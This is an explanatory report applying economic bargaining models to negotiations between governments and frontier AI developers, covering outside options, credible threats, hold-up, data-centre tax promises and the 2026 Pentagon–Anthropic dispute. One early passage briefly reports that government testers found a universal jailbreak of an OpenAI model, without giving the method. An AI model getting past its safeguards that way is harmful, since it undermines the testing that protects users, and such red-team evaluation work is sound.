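# Bargaining models of government and company power over frontier AI

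## What governments and AI developers want from each other

A handful of private companies build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Governments use these systems, write rules for them and sometimes decide when they may go on sale. A government that wants the best available model to search its own networks for flaws has to get it from a company, which in turn needs official approval to sell that model abroad or connect a new data centre to the grid. Economists and political scientists have long studied similar bargaining between mining companies and host states, and between arms makers and defence ministries. Their simple bargaining models predict which side should get the better terms and when the talks should fail. Those predictions can be checked against what happened in frontier AI in 2025 and 2026.

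### The developers and what they hold

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. Three American companies lead in late 2026: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT, the models behind ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI follow, as do several Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's essay for the Hudson Institute in Washington, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) as strategic institutions whose decisions now affect national security and military planning.

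AI developers' main asset is their models. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. The three leaders keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet, so they can cut a customer off. Most of the Chinese companies publish the weights of at least some models, which anyone with enough computing power can run. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back or withhold access to that model.

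Developers also have the people who know how to build the next model, and they know more than officials do about the faults of the current one. Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that this makes them indispensable partners for states and powers in their own right. The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 illustrates the knowledge gap. Experts at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past the model's safeguards rather than one that works for a single request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not test the final version properly, and everyone else had to rely on the company's word.

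Customers are another kind of asset, because they suffer when a government acts against their supplier. When a US export-control order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, the company objected that millions of people were already using one of them. AI users are also spread across many countries. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026).

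### What governments hold

Governments' first source of power is the law, since they can forbid what a company does and punish it for continuing. They are also large customers and can attach conditions to their spending. Export controls let them keep a technology from foreigners, and can apply to more than shipments abroad. The June order covered any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Governments can also charge for permission to export. In December 2025, President Trump announced that the chipmaker Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue, as the newsletter *AI Roundup 148* reported.

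Some of governments' less dramatic powers may matter as much. A large data centre needs land and a great deal of electricity, and public bodies in most countries have a say over both. Visas matter because the staff are international. By Segal's account, China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented, so a change in American visa rules changes who can work in an American laboratory. Governments can back all of these powers with force, by seizing property or arresting people. They seldom need to use force on companies, partly because companies know they can.

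Governments want capable models for their armed forces and offices, early warning of dangerous abilities, economic growth, and a lead over rival states, or at least a short lag. Developers want permission to sell, electricity and chips, foreign staff, government contracts, and rules they can accept. They also want to keep some say over how customers use their models, which Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over in early 2026.

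### Where the two sides meet

Three channels carry most of the dealings between them.

- Licensing is any arrangement, formal or not, in which a developer may release or export a model only with the government's consent.
- Procurement is government purchase of goods and services, including the contract terms the government sets as a buyer.
- Regulation is the making and enforcing of general rules that every company of a certain kind must follow.

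A government can control the release of a model without issuing a formal licence. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and according to Fried, only a restricted group of approved partners had access at first while federal agencies ran security evaluations. Governments can also influence the models themselves through procurement terms. US guidance from December 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The nearest examples of regulation are American state laws. California's SB 53 imposes duties meant to reduce catastrophic risks, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act at the end of 2025. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *AI #148*, called the RAISE Act New York's version of SB 53.

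Companies also lobby to change what legislators and officials decide. In July 2026, after the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restrictions on open models. Google and OpenAI signed it a day later, and 235 companies had signed by the end of the week, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (2026). Governments can also take ownership of companies, from a minority stake to outright nationalisation. China has gone further towards state ownership than the United States. @IT lists a state fund of about $8 billion among the ways Beijing supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and Segal sees little question that the Communist Party controls the relationship, even where a company's interests differ from the state's.

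The World Bank sorts the same activity by whether a government acts as an enabler, user or regulator of AI. These roles mostly match the other list, since governments procure AI as users and make rules as regulators. Licensing fits badly because deciding case by case whether a company may release a model is closer to negotiating than to making rules, which is one reason bargaining models suit the subject.

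### What a political-economy model is

A political-economy model is a deliberately simplified description of how people or organisations with power over each other behave. The modeller lists the players and what each one wants, can do and knows, then works out what would happen if everyone pursued their own aims sensibly. Agrawal, Gans and colleagues recommend using such models for AI in *Introduction*, which opens a volume of economics papers on AI and politics. They argue that stories about power become clearer, and testable, when restated in terms of incentives and of who knows what. Several papers in the volume deal with regulators who know less about a company's technology than the company does, which is the situation of Britain's testers in the GPT-5.5 case.

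Bargaining models deliberately simplify the two sides. Most treat each as a unitary actor, meaning that a government or a company acts like one person with one set of aims. This does not describe how the White House, the Commerce Department, Congress and the courts deal with AI. The models also include little about anger, friendship or ideology. A modeller can account for some of this by adding it to what a player "wants". But if the modeller assumes that the winner of every dispute must have wanted it more, the model fits any outcome and so cannot predict which one will occur.

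To test a bargaining model, someone has to state its prediction using facts that were available before the outcome. Suppose a model implies that a government will get better terms from the leading developer once a rival catches up. The prediction fails if the rival catches up, nothing else important changes, and the government's terms stay the same or get worse. The simplest bargaining models also imply that two well-informed sides never walk away from a deal that would benefit both. On its face, the Pentagon's break with Anthropic counts against these models. A defender could reply that no such deal existed, or that one side misjudged the other. Either reply may be right, but it needs evidence other than the breakdown itself.

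### The basic terms, in a café

All of these models use four terms, which a small example can introduce. A café buys its bread every morning from the bakery next door. If the two stopped doing business, the café would have to buy more expensive, day-old bread from a wholesaler across town. The bakery would have to sell the extra loaves to its own customers and would throw some of them away. These fallbacks are their outside options, meaning what each side gets if they reach no agreement.

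The surplus is what an agreement is worth to both sides together, beyond the sum of their outside options. Here it consists of the café's savings and better sandwiches, plus the loaves the bakery would otherwise throw away. The price of bread determines how they share the surplus. As long as both remain better off than with their outside options, a higher price moves money from the café to the bakery without changing the total surplus.

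Now a second bakery opens across the street. The café can ask its old supplier for a lower price and will probably get one, even if it never buys from the new bakery. The café has gained bargaining power, the ability to get better terms from the other side. Bargaining power should be identified by its source, here the second bakery, which was visible before anyone discussed prices. It would be circular to measure power by who came out ahead and then use that power to explain why they did.

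The last term is the credible threat, meaning one that the side making it would want to carry out if talks failed. A café owner who tells the bakery "I'll buy across the street" is making a credible threat. Threatening to close the café isn't credible unless the owner was about to retire anyway, even though the bakery would lose the same orders. Agrawal and colleagues report a similar argument about war from the political scientist Jon Lindsay, that willingness to accept losses often decides a conflict as much as firepower does. A state's most drastic powers raise the same doubt, because an order that shuts a developer down also takes its models away from every business and public office that relies on them.

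The second bakery is the part of the example that matters most for AI. A government that buys models may be able to switch developers, but a developer that needs an American export permit can get one only from the US government. How replaceable each side is therefore depends on the channel, such as procurement or export permits, and on how similar the leading developers are.

### How big the developers are, and how alike

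The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal. The ratio is more than thirty to one, though the comparison is rough because the government figure leaves out the military and the private figure covers many kinds of investment. Segal also cites OpenAI researchers who thought it plausible in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI exceeded the military research budget of nearly every country. Fried expects the planned stock-market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic to help bring in hundreds of billions of dollars more, much of it for data centres and chips.

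The best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are very close in measured ability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. In one snapshot of its *LLM Leaderboard*, which does not yet include the newest models, Google's best model scored 59, Anthropic's 58 and OpenAI's 57, followed by Meta's at 50, Moonshot's at 46 and SpaceXAI's at 35. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then took the lead with 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Fable kept its lead only on its most expensive setting, and at the next setting down the top models tied at 62. Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same list price, $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million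 of output, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

No developer stays ahead for long. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among the laboratories in early September 2026, and by November Google had reached first place and lost it again. On a separate index from the research group Epoch AI, which also combines many tests into one scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. No model since then had led for much more than three months, in data running to mid-2026. Models also fall quickly in rank. Claude Opus 4.5 was second of 148 models on the day it came out in November 2025, and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page now lists it 61st of 240. If a developer held back its best model for six months to put pressure on a government, the model would lose much of its value in the meantime.

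Substitutes from outside this group appear to be months behind. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), however, describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost closed. These findings can both be true, because in a field that moves this fast a small difference in scores can still take months to make up. For open-weight models, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The engineer Sebastian Raschka put it at 93 days for the best of them on December 3, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

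These numbers probably overstate how easily a customer can switch. Epoch AI warns that makers of open-weight models seem to tune them harder for the tests, so the true gap may be wider than the gap in scores. Open-weight models are also expensive to run, even though the weights are free. The recommended set-up for Moonshot's Kimi K3 calls for 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. Models with equal scores may also not be equally good products. The media company Every tried GPT-6.2 Astra across a team of 30, and nobody who tested it switched, according to thezvi. Security clearance is a further obstacle. Anthropic became the first developer with models on classified American networks in July 2025, and a rival with the same score but no authorisation could not replace it for work on those networks.

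Governments also differ in how easily they can replace a developer. The US government can choose among three leading domestic suppliers, all subject to its laws. The World Bank acknowledges that most developing countries have no realistic prospect of building a frontier model in the near future, and advises them to make sure that their national systems can work with several providers. Segal raises the possibility that a developer could cut off a weaker state in a dispute over tax or content rules. Such a state's only real outside option may be a Chinese model with published weights that is a few months old and runs on hardware the state can get.

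## How a simple bargaining model divides the gains

A country that can fall back on a slightly older Chinese model should get better terms from an American developer than a country with no fallback. To work out how much better, economists usually start from the Nash bargaining solution, a rule that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. In its usual form, it gives each side its outside option plus a share of the surplus:

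- The government gets dG + b(S − dG − dF).
- The developer gets dF + (1 − b)(S − dG − dF).

S is the total value of an agreement to the two sides. The government's outside option is dG and the developer's is dF (F for firm). Subtracting both from S leaves the surplus, and b, which is between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the surplus that goes to the government.

### Where the formula comes from

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) imagined two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's tastes completely. He then set out conditions that a sensible settlement between them should meet. They should never settle on one deal if another would leave both better off. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. And if they would pick a certain deal from a list, they should still pick it when some of the other deals are no longer available.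 The only rule that meets these conditions, however each person's satisfaction is scaled, is to choose the deal with the largest product of their gains, measuring each gain from what that person would get without cooperation.

If the two can pay each other in money, the product of their gains is largest when both gain the same amount, so b is 0.5. Later economists allowed for unequal bargainers by weighting the gains, so the two sides maximise (government's gain)^b × (developer's gain)^(1 − b).

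The division of gains depends partly on whether the two sides can pay each other in money. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack can only barter. Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, and gains 12 units of satisfaction while Jack gains 5. If those units were dollars and the two had cash, Bill would keep the ball, which he values more than Jack does, and pay Jack $5, so that each gained $9. Governments and AI developers trade largely in permits, contract clauses and access to models, which are harder to divide than cash, so the formula is a rough guide to their bargains.

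### A worked example

Suppose a government is negotiating to use a developer's best model in its offices and armed forces. An agreement would be worth 100 units to the two together. Without one, the government would use a weaker model worth 40 to it, and the developer would sell the computing power to other customers for 30. That leaves a surplus of 30. If b is 0.5, each side gets 15 on top of its outside option, for a total of 55 for the government and 45 for the developer. Nash's rule gives the same answer. The two gains of 15 multiply to 225, while giving the government 60 and the developer 40 would mean gains of 20 and 10 and a product of only 200.

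Now suppose the government can punish the developer if talks fail, say by telling its contractors to stop using the company's products, and that this would cut dF from 30 to 0. The agreement is still worth 100, but the surplus grows to 60. The government gets 40 + 30 = 70 and the developer gets 30. The threat moves 15 from the developer to the government, even though the government never carries it out.

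If a rival developer then releases a comparable model and raises dG to 60, the surplus falls to 40. The government gets 80 and the developer 20.

The government's payoff can also be written as (1 − b)dG + b(S − dF). At b = 0.5, the government gains half a point for every point it adds to its own fallback or takes from the developer's. At b = 0.9, it gains 0.1 points for every point it adds to its own fallback and 0.9 for every point it takes from the developer's. A government that already takes most of the surplus therefore gains little from a second supplier, which improves its own fallback, and a lot from being able to punish its current developer, which worsens the developer's fallback.

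No deal is possible when the two sides' outside options add up to more than the total they would divide, or dG + dF > S. For example, if the government's fallback is 60 and the developer could earn 50 elsewhere, their outside options total 110, and no division of 100 can give each side as much as its outside option. They part without either having made a mistake.

### What decides the share b

Nash's two people split the surplus evenly because Nash assumed they were equally skilled. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed how b could depend on patience instead. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys that model and its successors. In Rubinstein's model, two sides take turns making offers about how to divide a surplus, and each round of delay makes the surplus worth less to them. A side accepts any offer worth at least as much to it as waiting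 a round and making its own offer. The side making the offer can work out that amount and offers exactly that much, so the two settle in the first round.

Let δG be the value to the government today of receiving 1 in the next round, and let δF be the same for the developer. If the government makes the first offer, its share of the surplus is (1 − δF)/(1 − δGδF). With δG at 0.95 and δF at 0.90, that is 0.69. If the developer goes first, the government's share drops to 0.66. The advantage of going first disappears as the rounds get shorter, and the government's share, b, approaches rF/(rG + rF), where rG and rF are the rates at which delay reduces the value of a deal to each side. If a deal loses 10% of its value to the developer each month and 5% of its value to the government, b is about two thirds. In the worked example, that would move the split from 55–45 to 60–40.

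A developer whose model will be out of date within months is therefore in a weak position against a ministry that can wait. But during a war or before an election, a ministry may be in more of a hurry than the developer.

The exact value of b is less reliable than its direction. Binmore and colleagues also describe a variant in which each round of delay costs each side a fixed sum instead of a percentage. The side with the lower cost then takes all or nearly all of the surplus, even if the difference is tiny. Bargainers may also settle because they fear that talks will collapse by accident. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, replaced impatience with that fear and again arrived at Nash's solution, provided that the risk in any one round is small. When this risk matters much more than delay, b moves back towards one half.

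### When an outside option counts

In the formula, any improvement in a side's outside option gets it better terms, but in Rubinstein's setting the option helps only if it is worth more than the deal the side would otherwise get. Suppose neither side earns anything while the talks continue, and either can leave for good and take its outside option. If both are equally patient and offers follow one another quickly, they would split the 100 evenly. A government with an outside option of 40 gains nothing by threatening to leave, because the developer knows it would not give up 50 to get 40. If the option rises to 60, the government would leave rather than accept 50, so the developer has to offer 60, but no more.

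| Situation | dG | dF | Formula: government–developer | Alternating offers with exit: government–developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 30 | 55–45 | 50–50 |
| Government can punish | 40 | 0 | 70–30 | 50–50 |
| Government can punish and has a better rival supplier | 60 | 0 | 80–20 | 60–40 |

The last two columns differ because "no agreement" can mean different things. The survey by Binmore and colleagues distinguishes what each side gets while a dispute lasts, what it gets if an outside event ends the talks, and what it could get by choosing to leave. The formula uses either of the first two as the fallback. The third only sets the minimum a side will accept. In a wage dispute, for instance, the right fallback is the income that workers and the employer each have during the strike, even if the workers could find other jobs.

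The timing of a punishment therefore matters. A ban that takes effect while talks continue lowers the developer's income during the dispute, which improves the government's terms as in the formula. A ban that would start only after the government walked away does not change the terms if the government would be better off staying. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) reported that the rule ignoring options nobody would take up performed well against the conventional formula. However, the rule depends on details such as when a side can leave. If a side can leave as soon as its offer is refused, as in a quick telephone deal, the model allows outcomes in which the other side believes a "final offer" and outcomes in which it does not.

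### Threats that are costly to carry out

The punishment in the worked example cost the government nothing. Suppose instead that it would cost the government 20, because contractors it relies on would have to rebuild their software. If the developer believes the threat, the outside options become 20 and 0, the surplus is 80, and the government gets 60 instead of the 55 it would get with no threat. But if the talks failed, the government would have 20 if it punished and 40 if it didn't, so it would not punish. The developer can work this out, so it ignores the threat and the split stays at 55–45.

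Some threats leave the side making them worse off even if the other side believes them. If carrying out the punishment reduced the government's own payoff by 40, both outside options would be 0 and the government would get 50, less than if it never made the threat. With b at 0.5, a believed threat helps the side making it only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more.

In a second paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash has each side begin by choosing a threat, which is what it will do if the talks fail. These threats determine the outside options. The result depends on both sides being bound to carry out their threats, and the model does not explain what binds them.

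The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer often gains by giving up freedom of choice. In one of his examples, a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 makes an enforceable bet under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so his refusal to pay more is sincere and the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A government can do something similar by negotiating under a law that its legislature will not be back in session to change. A side can also pay some of the cost of a threat in advance. In an example from Rasmusen (2005), *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, a plaintiff with a meritless lawsuit who has already paid the lawyers has less to lose by going to trial. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*,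 extended Nash's threat model to repeated dealings and found that these make enforcement easier.

The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic in early 2026 are a hard case for this reasoning. Anthropic's contract barred using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to the legal publication Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Hegseth first threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the military, and within the week switched to designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The think tank R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* calls this sequence incoherent, because a technology cannot be both vital to national defence and a danger to it. In the model's terms, the threat to compel Anthropic implied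 that the Pentagon's outside option was poor, while the threat to shut it out implied that the Pentagon could manage without it.

Metz (2026) reported in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* that Anthropic was also the only company supplying AI for classified systems at the time of the ultimatum. The Pentagon still carried out its threat, although a developer reasoning from the simple model might have expected it to back down. Anthropic was to keep serving the military during a six-month transition, which made the punishment less harmful to the Pentagon and the threat more credible than it looked. The Pentagon may also have had reasons to punish Anthropic beyond this contract. Threats to take over a developer raise the same question, on a larger scale, of what the government would lose by acting.

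### Why talks fail when a deal exists

According to the formula, two sides that know S, dG, dF and b should never fight, yet fights happen. The same puzzle arises with war, which always destroys something the two sides could have shared. The political scientist James Fearon gives an example in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two players can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for it with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them at least $31.

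Unlike two armies, a government and a supplier can part without loss if their alternatives are good enough, so a cancelled contract may need no special explanation. If a penalty and a lawsuit follow, the dispute does need explaining, because it takes money and time. Fearon offers three explanations that do not require anyone to be irrational.

One reason talks can fail is that a party has private information and a reason to lie about it. Suppose the government's outside option is 40, and it thinks the developer's is equally likely to be 10 or 40. The government can make one final offer. If it offers 40, the developer will certainly accept and the government keeps 60. If it offers 10, it keeps 90 when the developer's outside option is 10 and falls back on 40 when the developer walks out, an average of 65. The low offer is therefore better for the government on average, but half the time it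 makes the talks fail, even though a deal would have been worth 20 more than the two outside options together. The high offer is better for the government only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the developer's outside option is 40.

Asking the developer would not help, since it would claim to have the better alternative either way. Fearon describes the same problem in the crisis of July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering" from St Petersburg. Actions are more convincing than words if they require a sacrifice that a side with a poor alternative would not make. A ministry might pay to install a rival's model, or a developer might turn down a contract it badly wants, but such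 actions can also bring the break closer.

Private information can also make both sides too confident. If each player in the $100 example is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80 and no split will satisfy both. Two sides heading to court can be in that position. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the designation was not "legally sound", and the Pentagon presumably expected to defend it. Showing that overconfidence caused the break would require each side's estimate of its chances from before the designation.

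Fearon's second explanation is that one side cannot commit itself to keeping a promise. Suppose a developer's power is growing fast and a deal is worth 100 in each of two years. If the government forces a showdown now, it will get 60 in both years but lose 10 once from the showdown itself, for a total of 110. If it waits, the developer will be strong enough next year to leave it only 5. The developer can offer at most the whole first year's value today, so waiting is worth at most 105 to the government, and it forces the showdown. A promise of 60 in each year would have given the government 120 and spared the developer its own losses from the showdown, but the developer would have no reason to keep that promise in the second year. Fearon's explanation of preventive war has the same structure.

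A company and a government can commit to a deal more easily than states at war can, because they can sign a contract and sue over it, while warring states have no court above them. But a government can change the law that the contract rests on, and its promise not to reopen terms once a developer has sunk money into a data centre is especially hard to believe.

The third explanation is that the stakes cannot be divided. Fearon doubts that this causes many wars, since the two sides can usually add money or other issues to the deal, or take turns. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, because the two sides could always draw lots for the prize, and the difficulty is making the loser accept the result. The stakes in the clash over "any lawful use" could in principle have been divided, even though a contract either allows autonomous weapons or does not.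 The parties could have defined the term more narrowly, required approval for each use, or given the disputed work to another supplier. Their failure to agree on any of these therefore needs another explanation.

Fearon adds the value of a reputation to these explanations. A state may fight over something minor because giving way would invite demands from others. Schelling had made the related point that the side with many other negotiations can say most convincingly that it cannot make an exception. The Pentagon was in that position. Hegseth's memorandum covered every AI contract in the department, so a concession to Anthropic would have given every other supplier a precedent. *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (Rosen, 2026) calls the designation unprecedented against an American company, which also made the designation hard for those suppliers to overlook.

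Damage to reputation can eliminate the surplus. In the starting example, an agreement is worth 100 and the outside options add up to 70. If any compromise would lose the government 20 in its dealings with other developers and lose the developer 15 with its staff and customers, the agreement is worth only 65. Because this is less than 70, the two sides will break off the deal even though the contract alone looks profitable. This explanation should carry weight only where the other negotiations were visible beforehand, as the Pentagon's were.

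Even well-informed sides can fail to settle. Schelling pointed out that they reach a deadlock when both bind themselves to incompatible demands before learning of the other's commitment. The survey by Binmore and colleagues describes a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford in which backing down carries a penalty and deadlock can occur. Raising the penalty does not necessarily make deadlock less likely. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, the two sides can choose how to treat each other while they disagree, and as a result patient and fully rational bargainers can delay a deal even when neither has private information.

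### Predictions to test

Each of these predictions assumes that nothing else important changes.

1. When a comparable rival becomes available to a government, its terms with its existing developer improve, even if it never switches.
2. If both sides can wait, an outside option affects the terms only once it is better than the deal on offer. A steady improvement in terms as the option gets better would favour the simple formula instead.
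3. A penalty in force during talks moves the terms more than the same penalty due to start after the talks end.
4. Developers give way to threats that would cost the government little to carry out, and resist costly ones unless a law, a public pledge or its dealings with other developers would make it hard for the government to back down.
5. The side that loses less from each month of delay gets better terms, and its terms get worse as a deadline of its own approaches.
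6. Talks break down most often where the two sides know little about each other's alternatives, as in a new relationship or after a sudden jump in what models can do.
7. A deal that requires one side to hold back after it has grown stronger fails or gets reopened, unless a court or some other outside body can enforce it.
8. Public disputes that set a precedent for other negotiations end in breakdown more often than private, one-off disputes over similar stakes.
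9. When both sides have good alternatives, they part quietly. A government that pays to punish a developer after a break usually has other developers to bargain with.

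## Investment that cannot move and threats to leave

A company choosing where to build a data centre can invite offers from several governments. Once it has built, it must deal with the one it chose, and that government can ask for more. Economists call it hold-up when one side demands better terms after the other has made a sunk investment, meaning one it cannot move or resell for close to its cost. Hold-up is a version of Fearon's commitment problem, because the company cannot rely on the government's promise to leave the terms alone.

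### A data centre and a promise about tax

Suppose a data centre costs 60 to build and yields 100 before tax. The government promises a tax of 20, which leaves the company a profit of 20. Nash's formula also splits the gain of 40 evenly, because neither side gets anything from the project if the company doesn't build.

Once the site is built, the company has spent the 60 whether it stays or goes. Closing the site and selling what it could elsewhere would recover only 10. The government can therefore take up to 90 before the company does better by leaving, and if it takes 90, the company loses 50. A company that foresees this does not build. It forgoes a profit of 20 and the government forgoes 20 in tax, although both wanted the deal.

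A much less greedy government would also deter the company from building. Suppose it reopens the talks after construction and the two sides evenly split the 90 that would be lost if the company left. The company pays 45 in tax and keeps 55, which is 5 less than it spent. Both sides bargain as well as they did before, but the company could have kept its 60 before construction and can now leave with only 10. It would build only if it expected the government to get no more than four ninths of the 90.

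*Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015) uses a similar model in which the government also gains the company's assets if talks fail. If the government could seize the data centre and earn 40 by running it, an even split of the remaining 60 would give the government 70 in total and the company 30. This may overstate the danger to AI companies, since a government that seized a data centre would still need engineers and a good model to run on it.

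### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how deals between multinational companies and their host countries change over the years, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how it works. At first the company has more bargaining power, because it could invest elsewhere or has skills the country lacks, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has invested, it cannot easily move the investment, and the government gains bargaining power. Local firms also learn the business and could one day replace the company, and if the project is very profitable, large sums visibly leave the country. The government responds by raising taxes, imposing new conditions or, in extreme cases, taking the company's assets.

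A company's outside option falls as soon as it sinks money into a country, while the government's outside option rises slowly through local learning. A country may therefore be able to force concessions from a company long before it could do without that company.

Scholars first applied the idea to mines and oil fields. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, one American company, Kennecott, obtained nearly full compensation and another, Anaconda, got none. Kennecott had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, which made it harder for the government to take its mines without paying, while Anaconda had no domestic allies.

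Results outside natural resources are much weaker, and Eden and colleagues cite one industry where power shifted from the government to the companies. The Mexican government was strongest before foreign carmakers entered, when they wanted access to its market. Once local suppliers and customers relied on the carmakers, and the government was hoping for their next technology, the carmakers were in the stronger position. A developer that sells a new model every few months to businesses that have built their software around it looks more like the carmakers than the copper companies.

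### What can make the promise believable

The one-off deal fails because the government loses nothing by breaking it. If the company would otherwise build again, breaking the deal loses the government that future investment. Suppose each data centre lasts one year, and the company builds a new one every year until the government breaks its promise, after which the company never returns. The government gets 20 a year if it keeps the promise, or a single payment of 90 if it breaks it. It does better by keeping the promise as long as it values a payment next year at 78% or more of the same payment today.

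A government that values next year's money at only 75% of today's would take the 90, because the whole stream of taxes is worth only 80 to it. The company can still make a deal work by starting small. In the first year it builds a data centre three quarters of the full size and pays no tax. After that it builds a full-sized one every year and pays 22.5 a year in tax. The government could seize 67.5 in the first year, but the future taxes are worth the same amount to it. From the second year it could seize 90, which is also what the taxes from then on are worth, so it never gains by breaking the deal. If the company discounts the future at the same rate, the arrangement is worth 82.5 to it, compared with 70 if it built at full size and paid 22.5 from the start.

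Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, proved a more general version. In their model, investment starts too low and rises over time, and under some conditions it reaches the efficient level. Meanwhile, the company's expected future returns fall. Vernon had noticed the same decline, but in this model it is part of the original deal, so nobody has broken a promise. That makes the obsolescing bargain harder to test, since a tax increase after construction could be either hold-up or the agreed end of a tax holiday.

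Companies have used such staging. After Canada introduced its National Energy Program in 1980, Imperial Oil cancelled a tar-sands project at Cold Lake. It later resumed the project in six stages, and an executive said the company wanted to "make sure the incentives are still there". Staging depends on both sides expecting the relationship to last. A government that expects to lose office next year has little reason to protect revenue that its successor will collect. And if both sides knew which round was the last, the government would break the deal in that round, so the company would refuse to invest for it, and the same reasoning would undo each earlier round.

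Foreign penalties for seizing property have a mixed record. A 1962 amendment required the United States to cut off aid to governments that took American property without proper compensation. The United States used the law once, against Sri Lanka in 1963, over the seizure of oil companies' distribution facilities. Sri Lanka then nationalised nearly all the remaining foreign petrol distributors. Thomas and Worrall explain that it had already lost the aid and had nothing further to lose.

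Contracts help somewhat. Mining agreements often contain "stability clauses", in which the government promises not to change taxes or other rules for 20 to 60 years. Mongolia offered such agreements under a very liberal mining law in 1997, then introduced a windfall profits tax in 2006 when metal prices boomed. Zambia introduced a similar tax in 2008. A contract can be governed by New York or London law, but as Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal point out, courts there cannot impose substantial penalties on a foreign state. Investment treaties between governments work better, though they have not stopped expropriation altogether. More modestly, the contract can specify how its terms will change if prices rise, so that a windfall does not become a reason to abandon it.

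### Tax holidays for data centres

Governments are now making such promises to attract AI investment. India has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators, and Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and discounted electricity, according to *AI's Political Impact*, chapter 6 of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. The chapter warns that countries may undercut one another until the public bears much of the risk while companies take much of the return. Public finances in many developing countries are already deteriorating.

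The World Bank also describes the danger to companies, using Vernon's term. Once a company has sunk money into a data centre or a chip factory, the host government can raise the preferential tax rate, renegotiate access to land or power, require companies to keep data in the country, or in extreme cases seize the site. The World Bank attributes the problem to sudden rule changes, because companies routinely invest in heavily regulated places. It expects companies that fear such changes to ask for higher returns, commit for shorter periods, transfer fewer capabilities and create less value locally, or not to invest at all.

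These two dangers make each other worse. In the example, suppose two identical countries compete for the data centre and drive the promised tax down from 20 to almost nothing. The winner then has almost no future tax revenue to protect, but it could still grab 90. The most generous promise is therefore the hardest to believe, unless the country gets something else from the project, such as jobs or computing power for its own companies. India's tax holiday has to stay in place through at least four general elections to run its full term.

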